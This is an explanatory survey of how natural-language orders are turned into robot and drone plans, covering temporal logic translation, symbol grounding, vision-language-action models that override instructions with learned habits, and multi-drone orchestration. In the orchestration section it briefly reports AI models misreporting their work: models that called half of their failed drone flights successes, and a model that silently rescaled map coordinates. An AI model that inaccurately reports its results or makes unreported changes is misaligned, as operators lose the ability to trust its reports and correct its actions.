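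Take the command "Check the bridge and the road within ten minutes." Let "bridge" be true at the moment a drone finishes filming the bridge, and "road" at the moment it finishes filming the road. The sentence then has two formulas:

- Both deadlines: F[0,10] bridge AND F[0,10] road
- Road deadline only: F bridge AND F[0,10] road

The words "within ten minutes" can apply to the whole job or only to the road. Suppose a drone finishes photographing the road in minute 8 and the bridge in minute 14. That flight satisfies a formula that sets the deadline only for the road, but violates one that sets it for both. An operator who needed both by minute ten would get the bridge pictures four minutes late, even though the plan satisfied the road-only formula. But if the bridge could have waited, a planner given both deadlines might report that the job is impossible.

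Small changes to a formula can greatly change its meaning. For example, combining both deadlines into F[0,10] (bridge AND road) requires the two to be true at the same moment, so a single drone would have to finish filming both at once.

Signal temporal logic can also measure by what margin a flight satisfies or violates a formula. For the school, the measure could be the drone's distance from it minus 150 metres. "Always" takes the lowest value during the flight, so a closest approach of 160 metres scores 10, and one of 140 metres scores −10, a violation. "Eventually" takes the highest value. If the flight that scored 10 must also come within 50 metres of the bridge and gets as close as 20, that part scores 30. AND takes the lower of its two parts, so the whole formula scores 10. A planner can use this number to choose the route with more room for error.

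### Keeping several readings

Most systems that translate commands into logic return one formula, so users can't see when a command had other possible readings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator that returns every reading the grammar allows. Its main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The robot may drive through A on its way to B if "while avoiding A" applies only to reaching C, but it may not enter A at all if the phrase applies to the whole command.

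The translator first uses a parser to work out how the words of a sentence fit together, keeping up to 40 possible structures instead of only the best one. It then uses fixed templates to turn each structure into a logical formula, where "reach" becomes "eventually", "avoid" becomes "always not", and "within 10 seconds" becomes a time bound. Finally, it merges formulas with the same meaning and adds up their scores, so the user sees each reading only once.

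The test set had 12 sentences. Seven had one reading each, and the translator returned exactly one formula for each. The team had identified a total of 14 readings for the other five by hand, and the translator found all 14. ChatGPT, asked to list the readings of the same five sentences, found 11. It missed both readings of a command to go to B and then to C, each within its own time limit, "while avoiding A". In one of its answers, the robot had to avoid A only once it reached C, instead of on the way there.

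Twelve sentences built from the same few phrases are enough to show that the method works, but not how it would handle ordinary speech. Fushimi and colleagues note that a different prompt could change ChatGPT's result. The translator also needs explicit times. In the road-only reading of the bridge command, the bridge has no deadline, so the translator would probably need an extra assumption to produce the formula for that reading.

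The robot should not choose between readings by their scores. In the sentence about reaching B and then C, the reading that bans A only on the second leg got 99% of the score, and the reading that bans it throughout got 1%. In all five ambiguous sentences, a narrower ban scored higher than a ban covering the whole journey. The scores reflect how the parser usually attaches phrases, not how dangerous A is. A system that took the top-scoring formula would choose the more permissive reading every time, which is the wrong default if A is a school.

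### Tying words to the system's own symbols

A formula also needs grounding, because "eventually bridge" cannot steer a drone unless "bridge" corresponds to an entry available to the planner. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this link. Its system receives a list of everything the machine's software has a name for: kinds of things (such as rooms and objects), individual things, and the actions or conditions that can apply to them.

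For "Eventually pick up the package from room A", GinSign first replaces everything after "Eventually" with a placeholder, prop1. It then translates "Eventually prop1" into F prop1. Finally, to work out what prop1 stands for, it chooses the action "pick up" from the list, looks up what kinds of thing that action takes, and chooses the package and the room from entries of those kinds. The finished formula is F pick_up(package1, roomA).

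Choosing the action first makes the problem much smaller. The warehouse in the test has five actions or conditions and 82 named things of two kinds. If the things split evenly between the kinds, an action that needs one of each could be filled in 41 × 41 = 1,681 ways. GinSign instead makes one choice among five and then two choices among 41. This is easy enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018. Choosing the action first also prevents invalid commands, such as picking up a room.

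English and colleagues tested it on VLTL-Bench, a set of commands for traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. They compared it with Lang2LTL, an earlier system that matches words to entries by similarity of meaning. Both produced the right logical structure every time. The table shows how often the formula was right when the names also had to be right.

| Setting | GinSign | Lang2LTL |
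|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 98.3% | 73.6% |
| Search and rescue | 93.4% | 59.0% |
| Warehouse | 95.0% | 38.8% |

In the warehouse, Lang2LTL's formulas had the correct structure but the wrong names in 61% of cases. The warehouse was the hardest setting because people's words for the items did not resemble the names in the software. A roads department would have the same problem if its staff called a bridge "the old mill crossing" and its database listed it as "BR-0417".

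GinSign's high figures come from settings it had seen in training. When the team left one setting out of training, at least 94% of its choices of things in that setting were still correct, but its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed answers, fell to between 61% and 68%. GinSign also has no time bounds, so it could not write either formula for the bridge and the road. Because it always picks an entry from the list, it would presumably pick some other bridge if the right one were missing.

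### What the planner can guarantee

The main argument for logic is that a planner can prove its plan satisfies the formula. To do this, it turns the formula into a chart of progress. For "film the north bridge, then the south bridge", the chart has three states: waiting for the north bridge, waiting for the south bridge, and finished. The planner searches for actions that lead to "finished" and rejects any that break a rule along the way. In LIMP, a system described by Quartey, areas the robot is told to avoid become obstacles on the map, so the route planner goes round them.

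Quartey explains that such a plan is proved correct only relative to the formula, the grounding of its symbols, and the software's model of what each action does. If the formula omits the bridge's deadline, "bridge" points to the wrong entry, or "film" does not reliably produce a usable picture, the job goes wrong even though the proof holds. The planner has no access to the operator's intent, so it cannot check whether the formula matches it.

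Even a sensible-looking formula can allow behavior the operator would not expect. The usual translation of "film the north bridge, then the south bridge" is F (north AND F south), which requires the drone to film the north bridge and, at the same time or later, the south bridge. A drone could satisfy it by filming south, north and south again, or by filming both bridges in one high shot. "Always" causes a different problem, because no finite flight can prove that a drone will stay away from the school forever. A designer can instead require the drone to stay away until the mission is complete.

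Quartey compared all three forms of plan on 150 instructions in five real environments. One version chose skills as SayCan does, one wrote programs as Code as Policies does, and LIMP wrote temporal logic. All three used the same 2023 language model, and the first two also used LIMP's software for finding objects and planning routes. A plan counted as successful if it met every requirement of the instruction, including those about place and order.

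| Type of instruction | Number | Skills | Program | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, fixed phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 75% | 46% | 79% |
| Indirect requests | 25 | 96% | 68% | 76% |
| Complicated order of events | 37 | 35% | 38% | 65% |
| Order plus spatial descriptions | 39 | 38% | 38% | 79% |

As counts, the results are 95 successes for skills, 82 for programs and 118 for logic. Logic had its largest advantage on instructions that restricted the order of events or the route. Skills and programs produced reasonable lists of goals but often failed to avoid one thing while approaching another, because the avoidance applies to the route between goals. Skills did best on indirect requests, such as when a speaker who likes fruit asks for "something I would like" to be put on the sofa. The translation into logic was poor at filling in what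 the speaker had left unspecified.

The 32 failures with logic show that the guarantee doesn't ensure LIMP does what the speaker wanted. For instructions with a complicated order of events, LIMP had a formula in every case, but its sequence of goals matched what the speaker wanted in only 76% of them. A current model would probably improve all the scores. The comparison also somewhat favours LIMP, because Quartey's team built it and set up the two rivals.

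### Spotting the same mistake in each form

Suppose an operator wants both the bridge and the road checked within ten minutes, but the interpreter applies the deadline only to the road. As a skill list, the plan is "take off, fly to the bridge, film, fly to the road, film, done". The list is easy to follow, but it doesn't include the deadline, so it would look the same if the interpreter had correctly applied the deadline to both.

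If the plan is a program, a mistake in it is visible before the program runs. For example, a timer might cover filming the road but not filming the bridge. A careful programmer could notice this, unless the timer is inside another function or the program is long. Tool calls are harder to check in advance, because the model writes the later ones only after the machine has started work.

The only mistake in the formula is a missing [0,10]. Someone who reads temporal logic can find it quickly, but few drone operators do. LIMP therefore turns the progress chart back into English sentences for the user to correct. It does this with fixed rules rather than a second language model, which could hide the error. Fushimi and colleagues instead suggest showing the user a route for each interpretation of the command, so that even an operator who has never seen a formula can tell that one route crosses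 the school grounds.

A system can combine these forms, for example by planning with tool calls and using a formula only to state the limits and block any plan that breaks them. Judging by Quartey's results, logic is most worth the effort when a command restricts the order of events or names places to avoid. The comparison did not test deadlines, because LIMP's formulas have no time bounds. For "take off and film the north bridge", a list of skills works just as well and is easier for the operator to read.

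## Do robots trained to map words straight to movement follow the words?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) gives the operator no plan to read, unlike a skill list or a series of tool calls, so the operator can find out how it interpreted an instruction only by watching the robot. In several recent tests, robots mostly did the task that their training had paired with the scene, even when the instruction asked for something else.

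### How a VLA learns

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of pictures and text, and adapt it to control a robot. A recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 4 billion belong to the vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction. Another 860 million belong to a smaller network, the "action expert", which turns the results into a short stretch of movement. The robot carries out some or all of that movement, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

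The training data consists mostly of demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a task. Each recording contains camera images, the robot's joint positions, the movements that followed and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated movement as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction. But if the images alone are enough to predict the movement, the network can do well without using the instruction.

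The images often are enough. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that people usually collect demonstrations by repeating one task in one fixed scene, so a cabinet in the picture almost always means "open the cabinet". They describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(movement | picture, words) = P(movement | picture) × P(words | movement, picture) / P(words | picture)

Suppose every training flight at the north bridge came with the words "film the bridge". P(words | picture, movement) and P(words | picture) are then both 1, so they cancel out and leave P(movement | picture), which the network can learn without using the words. If half the flights had instead come with the words "film the road" and filmed the road below, the picture alone would give each movement a probability of 0.5. The words "film the road" would raise the probability of the road movement to 0.5 × 1 /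 0.5 = 1 and lower that of the bridge movement to 0, so the network would have to use the words to predict the movement.

The training data also contains far more images than words. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *LA4VLA* that one recording can pair hundreds or thousands of images with movements but usually has a single instruction. That instruction stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and lifts an object.

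### What a high score can hide

To measure how much the instructions matter, Lian and colleagues trained a model without them. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that had the instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| LIBERO task group | With instructions | Without instructions |
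|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer are used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, so the picture can't show which one the operator wants. The model without instructions still averages 71% across the four groups, so the normal model's published average of 96.5% is weak evidence that it follows instructions.

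Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this weakness as "scene entropy", the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. LIBERO's scene entropy is 0.88 bits, which is less than the uncertainty between two equally likely tasks. Their own benchmark's is 3.78 bits, about the uncertainty among 14 equally likely tasks.

The experiment by Lian and colleagues shows that a model can pass many tests without being given the command. It doesn't show that a model ignores a command it is given, and the normal model could not have scored 97.4% on Goal if it ignored commands. A better test is to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task.

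### The same scene with a different request

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) changed only the instruction and left everything on the simulated table where it was. They tested π0.5, a 2025 VLA from Physical Intelligence, on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones.

| What changed | Example | New tasks | Success |
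|---|---|---|---|
| The object | Pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| The destination | Place it on the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0% |
| The description of its position | The bowl to the right of the plate, not of the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action | Open the drawer instead of moving a bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

The robot never redirected an object to a new destination in 260 attempts. Its success rate with new objects ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks, which suggests that some requests happened to match movements from training.

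A low score could also mean that the robot understood the request but lacked the skill. To distinguish this from ignoring the words, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the robot did instead in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Their simulated benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. The model π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the task from its training in 60.9%.

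*MESA* (2026) summarizes this kind of comparison with a "language following rate", which is how often the robot does the requested task when it completes any feasible task. These figures for π0.5 give a rate of 13.2 / (13.2 + 60.9), or about 18%. The rate excludes attempts that complete nothing, so clumsiness affects it much less than it affects the ordinary success rate.

Fang and colleagues also removed the object used in the old task from 15 of the scenes. π0.5's success rate on the same instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. In many of the failures, the robot was able to do what was asked but didn't because the familiar object was present. The remaining failures must have other causes, such as difficulty recognizing or grasping the new object.

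### Do the newest models still do it?

In the most recent check, from October, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Encoded but Not in Control*) asked robots to handle a different object from the one in the original instruction. The new object was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Their results in the table show how often each model completed the task with the requested object and with the original one.

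| Model | Setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM (world-action) | Simulation | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | Simulation | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The fault therefore also appears on real robots, at least in the six scenes tested. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 could tell almost perfectly which object the instruction named, so the words did reach the network, but that information seldom determined the movement.

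Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks, may be part of the cause. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's internal patterns for different instructions grouped by the object each instruction named. Afterwards, the patterns in its middle layers grouped mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this shift causes the fault. If it does, a roads department could introduce the fault by fine-tuning a good general model on demonstrations of only one task at each bridge.

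Training several tasks in each scene doesn't fully solve the problem. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on 75 simulated tasks in only six types of scene, so the models had to use the words to tell tasks apart. They scored intent separately from execution, so a robot got credit for choosing the right object or route even if it then fumbled. On spatial instructions from training, such as picking the object to the left of another, π0.5 scored 99.1% for intent. When the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, it scored 45.5%. An older model, π0, fell from 98.2% to 0%.

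Guo and colleagues conclude that the models use an instruction mostly as a label for a learned movement. Using a better language model did not help. A robot built on one that correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about a scene still had an intent score of 6.3% after the objects moved. In a small pilot with a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, though the new instructions also involved different combinations of picking and stacking.

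Neither October's tests nor those by Guo and colleagues included π0.7 or Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had not encountered before. They trained it with much more detailed prompts, including the next small step in words ("open the fridge door"), pictures of what the scene should look like after that step, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. People can also coach it aloud through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. This is a real advance, but following an unfamiliar request in a familiar scene is harder, because the robot has already learned habits there.

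### Following what to do and how to do it

An operator may also want to specify how the robot does a task, for example "grasp the carrot by its green end". Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested such instructions separately on five models in simulation. Two of the five, including the one by Lian and colleagues, were designed to follow instructions better.

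The team collected videos of failed attempts and had another AI model watch each one and write a correction of one or two sentences. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections matched the actual failure. The robot then tried again from the same starting position with either the correction, a reversed version of it (such as "right" for "left"), or no advice but new random numbers, which can change the result because these models generate movements from random noise.

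| Second attempt | Three general models | Two models built to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers, no advice | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correct advice | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Reversed advice | 11.8% | 3.4% |

The comparison with the first row is somewhat unfair, because the attempts with advice reused the random numbers that had already led to failure. It is better to compare correct advice with reversed advice, and the difference between them was not statistically clear for any of the five models.

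Corrections during the movement did no better. When a second model monitored the robot and added a correction only after detecting a failure, average success fell from 69.4% to 68.2% for the general models and from 62.8% to 61.5% for the other two. When the second model gave a new instruction at every check, success fell to 56.5% and 45.8%, respectively. Wrong advice from the second model may account for part of that drop.

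Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, in which a single instruction covers a whole recording. They kept the recordings and added a sentence describing the movement in each segment, about 273,000 sentences in all. After training with these sentences, the robot moved in the direction given in the correction in about 84% of cases, compared with 53% for models trained without them and 50% expected by chance. Success at the tasks did not consistently improve.

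The extra training also helped only with the kinds of advice its new sentences covered. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction told the robot which side was open. In every successful attempt, by every model, the robot passed over the barrier. When the instruction named the end of the carrot to grasp, the models with the extra training chose the correct end in 35.3% of their successful attempts, which is no better than guessing.

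Lin and colleagues found that a picture can even reverse a simple direction. They trained a VLA on short movements such as "lower the object". With the normal picture, 98% of the movements it predicted went in the commanded direction, but only 35% did when the picture came from a movement in the opposite direction. An operator who calls "left" to a VLA in the middle of a movement therefore can't rely on the arm going left, and a stop order should not have to pass through the VLA.

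### Training with more varied requests

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks in each scene. Hou and Zhao cite an earlier audit that found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training data were unique. When they trained π0.5 on one of their new tasks, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. Training on five new tasks and one original raised success on the five new tasks from 0% to 28%. When they mixed in all 40 original tasks, success on the five new tasks was only 4%.

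Those results all came from simulation. Fang and colleagues got more encouraging results from a real arm, with 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene. On four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two. A few demonstrations of other tasks can therefore help a lot when the movements are similar, though they don't prepare the robot for every request.

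Lin and colleagues first trained their model on 33,000 short movements with instructions but no images, so it could not rely on what it saw. Combined with ordinary training, this raised average success on real-robot tasks to 83.3%, which was 45 percentage points higher than with no pretraining. Part of that gain comes from having more training, and the figure measures success at ordinary tasks, not obedience to conflicting requests.

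### Strengthening the effect of the words

Another remedy increases the influence of the instruction while the robot is working. Fang and colleagues calculate two movements at each step, one from the picture alone and one from the picture and the instruction, and then exaggerate the difference:

final movement = picture only + strength × (picture and words − picture only)

Suppose the robot would move its hand 10 cm to the right if given only the picture, and 4 cm to the right if also given the instruction. With a strength of 1.5, the final movement is 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm to the right. With a strength of 3, it is 8 cm to the left. Setting the strength too high makes the robot less accurate.

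In simulation, the best version raised π0.5's success on new requests from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. On the real arm, average success rose by 17.2 percentage points, and the robot touched the right object 9.4 points more often. Combined with two demonstrations of each alternative task, it raised the number of successes in 40 attempts from 22 to 30. Calculating both movements increased the delay from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

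When Guo and colleagues tried a similar method at a strength of 1.5, π0.5's intent score on trained tasks dropped from 93.6% to 43.6%. They argue that each of their scenes allows many tasks, so the movement predicted from the picture alone is only a guess, and exaggerating the difference from that guess adds noise. The method seems to suit robots with one strong habit per scene.

Lian and colleagues apply a related idea during training, rewarding the model when its planned movement reveals more about the instruction than the picture alone does. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A real arm asked to pick one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. But in the simulated scenes of Guo and colleagues, a model trained this way had an intent score of 0% when both the layout and the wording changed, compared with 14.8% for a similar model trained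 without the method.

### Rewriting the order first

The last remedy puts a language model in front of the robot's network without changing the network itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated drones in *Speaking the Navigator's Language*. Their navigator, OpenFly, had learned from detailed instructions, such as to turn right and fly 30 metres straight ahead to a grey, flat-roofed building. A person would more likely say "Fly toward the building ahead."

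The team tested the same 203 flights with different wordings of the instructions. A flight succeeded if the drone ended within 20 metres of the target. Sixteen annotators wrote the human instructions, one for each flight. A language model wrote the "weak" instructions, which were short versions in the style of human examples.

| Instruction given to the navigator | Successful flights | Success |
|---|---|---|
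| Detailed original | 63 of 203 | 31.03% |
| Weak | 31 of 203 | 15.27% |
| Weak, after rewriting | 77 of 203 | 37.93% |
| Human | 23 of 203 | 11.33% |
| Human, after rewriting | 66 of 203 | 32.51% |

The rewriting model, TGIT, receives the short instruction and one or more camera images and writes a command in the style of the commands the navigator was trained on. To train TGIT, Chen and colleagues collected 100 cases in which the navigator succeeded with the detailed instruction but failed with the short one. The drone clearly had the skill, so the problem was probably the wording. TGIT wrote three versions of each command, the navigator flew all of them in the simulator, and training made TGIT more likely to write the versions that led to better flights.

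The test flights improved the results. Without them, prompting a language model to rewrite the weak instructions gave 19.70%, and training it to imitate the detailed originals gave 29.55%. The figure for human instructions is less certain because one passage of the paper describes that test as unmeasured, although the results table and the abstract both report it.

The 203 flights took place in the same simulated setting that supplied the training cases. In settings new to both TGIT and the navigator, rewriting raised success on weak instructions from 4.95% to 20.79%. Rewriting can't supply a skill that the navigator lacks. The gains were small with two weaker navigators, and one of them never succeeded in unfamiliar settings, however the instructions were worded.

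TGIT also writes its command before the flight and doesn't revise it if the view changes. Its training rewards reaching the target by an efficient route, but the score doesn't account for places to avoid. If a rewritten command left out "stay away from the school", a drone that flew straight over the playground to the correct bridge would still count as a success.

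## How is one order divided among many machines?

The robots and drones described so far mostly worked alone. When an order goes to several machines, an orchestrator has to split it into tasks, assign each to a suitable machine, decide the sequence of the tasks and keep the machines from interfering with each other. If a machine fails, the orchestrator has to give its work to another.

### Two bridges and three drones

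Suppose an operator has three drones to carry out the command "Check the two bridges within ten minutes, and stay away from the school." Drones 1 and 2 carry cameras. Drone 3 carries a radio relay instead, because a hill blocks direct contact with both bridges.

The orchestrator splits the order into three tasks: filming the north bridge, filming the south bridge and relaying the pictures. The operator never mentioned relaying, but without it no pictures would arrive. The deadline and the school are limits that the orchestrator has to attach to every task. If it attached the school limit only to the filming tasks, drone 3 could hover over the playground.

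Drone 3 can only relay. The other two drones' tasks depend on where they are. The table gives invented times from the start of the mission to the end of filming.

| Drone | North bridge | South bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |

A simple rule would start with the quickest pairing and send drone 1 to the north bridge. Drone 2 would then have to film the south bridge, and the job would take 7 minutes. If the drones swap bridges, both finish in 4 minutes. Because the job ends only when the last drone finishes, the orchestrator should try to shorten the longest flight.

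There are only two ways to assign two drones to two bridges, but more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten drones to ten sites, so orchestrators often use shortcuts. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes one for drones that share a base. The software starts with the farthest point and gives each point to the drone that would have the shortest round trip with that point added. Each drone then repeatedly flies to the nearest point left on its list.

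The order of the tasks also matters, because drone 3 has to be in position before the others fly behind the hill. Drones 1 and 2 fly out on paths that do not cross, but they may return to the same landing site at the same time, so the orchestrator gives them different heights or makes one wait.

Suppose drone 1 fails on its way to the south bridge. Drone 2 finishes at the north bridge in minute 4 and needs another 5 minutes to fly south and film, so it finishes in minute 9. The 7-minute plan would have left less time to replace a failed drone. If drone 2 had failed after minute 5 of that plan, drone 1, waiting at the north bridge, could not have replaced it before the deadline.

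If drone 1 goes silent, it may have lost only its radio link and still be filming when drone 2 arrives, so the orchestrator should keep other drones away from drone 1's height until it has located drone 1.

### One misreading reaches every drone

Suppose the town has an old school building, now flats, and a new school near the river. The interpreter links "the school" to the old building, and the orchestrator copies that building's boundary into all three sets of instructions. Every drone then treats the new school's playground as open ground. Their reports agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

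When three drones share one interpretation of an order, it is less likely that any of them gets it wrong, but more likely that all of them do, than if three human pilots each interpreted it separately. If each pilot had an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong school, the chance that at least one would be wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the chance that all three would be wrong is 0.1%. With one shared interpretation, both figures are 10%. Real pilots would be less independent than this, because an ambiguous phrase can mislead several people in the same way.

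Sautenkov and colleagues saw a shared error in a prototype where the language model wrote its own code to divide the routes. One model changed the scale of the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every drone's route. The team then moved this task into a fixed function that the model can call but not rewrite. This prevents that kind of arithmetic error, but not a wrong choice of places.

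### How many machines can one person supervise?

A person directing robots one at a time can handle only so many. Sautenkov and colleagues cite research from 2004 and 2005 that ties the limit to two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Servicing time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on. The usual rule is:

maximum number of robots = neglect time / servicing time + 1

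With a neglect time of 60 seconds and a servicing time of 15 seconds, one operator can handle at most 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 robots. While the first robot works alone for 60 seconds, the operator can service the other four for 15 seconds each and then return to the first.

Five is the best case, because the rule assumes that the robots need attention one at a time and that the operator loses no time remembering what each one was doing. If two drones need help at once, one has to wait.

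An interpreter can shorten servicing time and lengthen neglect time. If the operator speaks one sentence instead of plotting a route, servicing might take 5 seconds instead of 15, which raises the limit to 13. If the machine can carry out a plan of several steps by itself, neglect time might rise from 60 to 180 seconds, which also gives 13. Both changes together give 37, which would need testing with real operators before anyone relied on it.

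The interpreter can also make both times worse. Reading and approving its plan might add 10 seconds to each service, which would bring the total to 25 seconds and lower the limit to three. A misread command shortens neglect time. The operator may believe that a drone can be left alone for a minute when it has been flying to the wrong bridge from the start. Status reports may not help, since the models tested by Ramos Silva and Burke described half of their failed drone flights as successes.

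The rule applies only partly when one order goes to a whole group, because the operator instructs every drone with the same sentence. But the operator still has to look at what the drones send back. In tests of UAV-SwarmAgent, a typical mission produced 37 pictures marked as possible incidents, and many were false alarms. At five seconds a picture, checking them would take about three minutes.

### How much time do extra drones save?

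UAV-SwarmAgent accepts orders such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A language model at the base works with a model that reads images to mark up to 15 points on an old aerial map. A building gets one point. A forest or a stretch of water gets several evenly spaced points, because a drone sent to a single point would not survey the whole area. As the drones fly their routes, a small model checks their pictures for signs such as smoke.

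Sautenkov and colleagues ran 255 simulated missions involving house fires, wildfires, vehicle collisions and oil spills, using three recent models as planners. The drones found the incident in 244 missions (95.7%). A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident, regardless of the number of false alarms. In five of the 11 failures, the planner had put no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the small model failed to detect it.

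For house fires, the team compared one to five drones on the same 30 maps. Average flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, a saving of 28%. This formula describes the results well:

flight time in seconds = 332 + 174 / number of drones

The 332 seconds are mostly the trip from the base to the area and back, which every drone has to make. The remaining 174 seconds can be divided among the drones. According to the formula, the second drone saves 87 seconds and the fifth only about 9. When the team added the time for planning and checking pictures, the total fell from 657 to 533 seconds, and nearly all of that gain came from the second drone.

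The formula implies that no number of drones could make the flight more than 1.52 times as fast. But the team found that another formula, with no such limit, fits equally well for one to five drones, so the results don't show how much twenty would help. Jobs with more work to divide should benefit more. By the team's calculation, photographing the whole area would take one drone 2,432 seconds and five drones 719, which is more than three times as fast.

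The simulation had no wind, obstacles or batteries, and the team chose the settings for detecting incidents on the same maps it used for the tests. No operators took part, so the study doesn't show whether a person would catch a bad set of points before launch.

### Reaching the right places is not enough

In UAV-SwarmAgent, the model chooses the points and a fixed function then handles the routes. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) instead had language models control ten simulated drones from take-off to landing. The models did this through tool calls and read the drones' positions as they went. Six models from 2025 attempted four missions ten times each.

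In two of the missions, the drones had to spread out to cover a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres. Only one of these missions provided a planning tool that calculated each drone's position. In the third, the drones had to form a star without colliding. In the fourth, they collected readings from ground sensors, and the model decided whether to water a field.

| Model | Coverage with tool | Coverage without tool | Star | Watering |
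|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Low | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The two coverage columns are not directly comparable. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off its motors. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and later landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided. Iannoli and colleagues describe GPT 5.2 as doing better without the tool, but the easier test may explain the difference. Grok's results are stronger evidence that the tool helped, because its pass rate fell from 70% with the tool to 0% without it, even though the test without it was easier.

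With the tool, GPT 5.2 often sent the drones to the right places but then failed to land them all and switch them off. Grok would have scored 100% if reaching the positions had been enough. These failures happened even though the software reminded a model whenever it tried to finish with drones still in the air or motors still on.

For the star, the team assigned each drone a distant place so that the drones' paths were likely to cross. GPT 5.2 had three collisions in its ten runs and GLM had two. The planning tool chose the places but did not keep the routes apart, so the models had to avoid collisions themselves.

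In the watering mission, the rule was to water if average humidity was 57% or lower, or if the temperature was 30 °C or higher. One line of ordinary code would apply this rule correctly every time. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek collected every reading in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%, because GPT 5.2 watered too often and DeepSeek too rarely.

Newer models would probably do better, and with ten runs each, small differences between models mean little. Still, these failures and the shifted routes in UAV-SwarmAgent's prototype both suggest that the language model should work out what the operator wants, while ordinary code should divide the routes, keep the drones apart, apply numerical rules and confirm that every drone has landed.

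### What an operator's review adds

Machines with different abilities depend on each other more than identical drones do. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a team of three drones. One mapped obstacles from high up, one searched for survivors at low altitude with a thermal camera, and one relayed radio signals. The searcher could not fly low in an area until the mapping drone had covered it. The relay had to stay within 400 metres of both other drones and within a kilometre of the base.

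The operator gives the order by voice or by marking a picture. A language model turns it into a structured record with the task, target, priority and limits, then writes a program for all three drones. Before the drones fly, the operator sees a short summary and can also read the model's reasoning and the code. If the operator rejects the plan, the model writes a new one based on the operator's correction.

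Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, tried four methods in ten random disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. A collision, a lost radio link or flight into a zone of strong wind counted as an immediate failure. The operators rated their workload from 0 to 100.

| Method | Success | Survivors found | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
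| Plain language model | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Full system without operator review | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Full system with operator review | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s | 28.3 |

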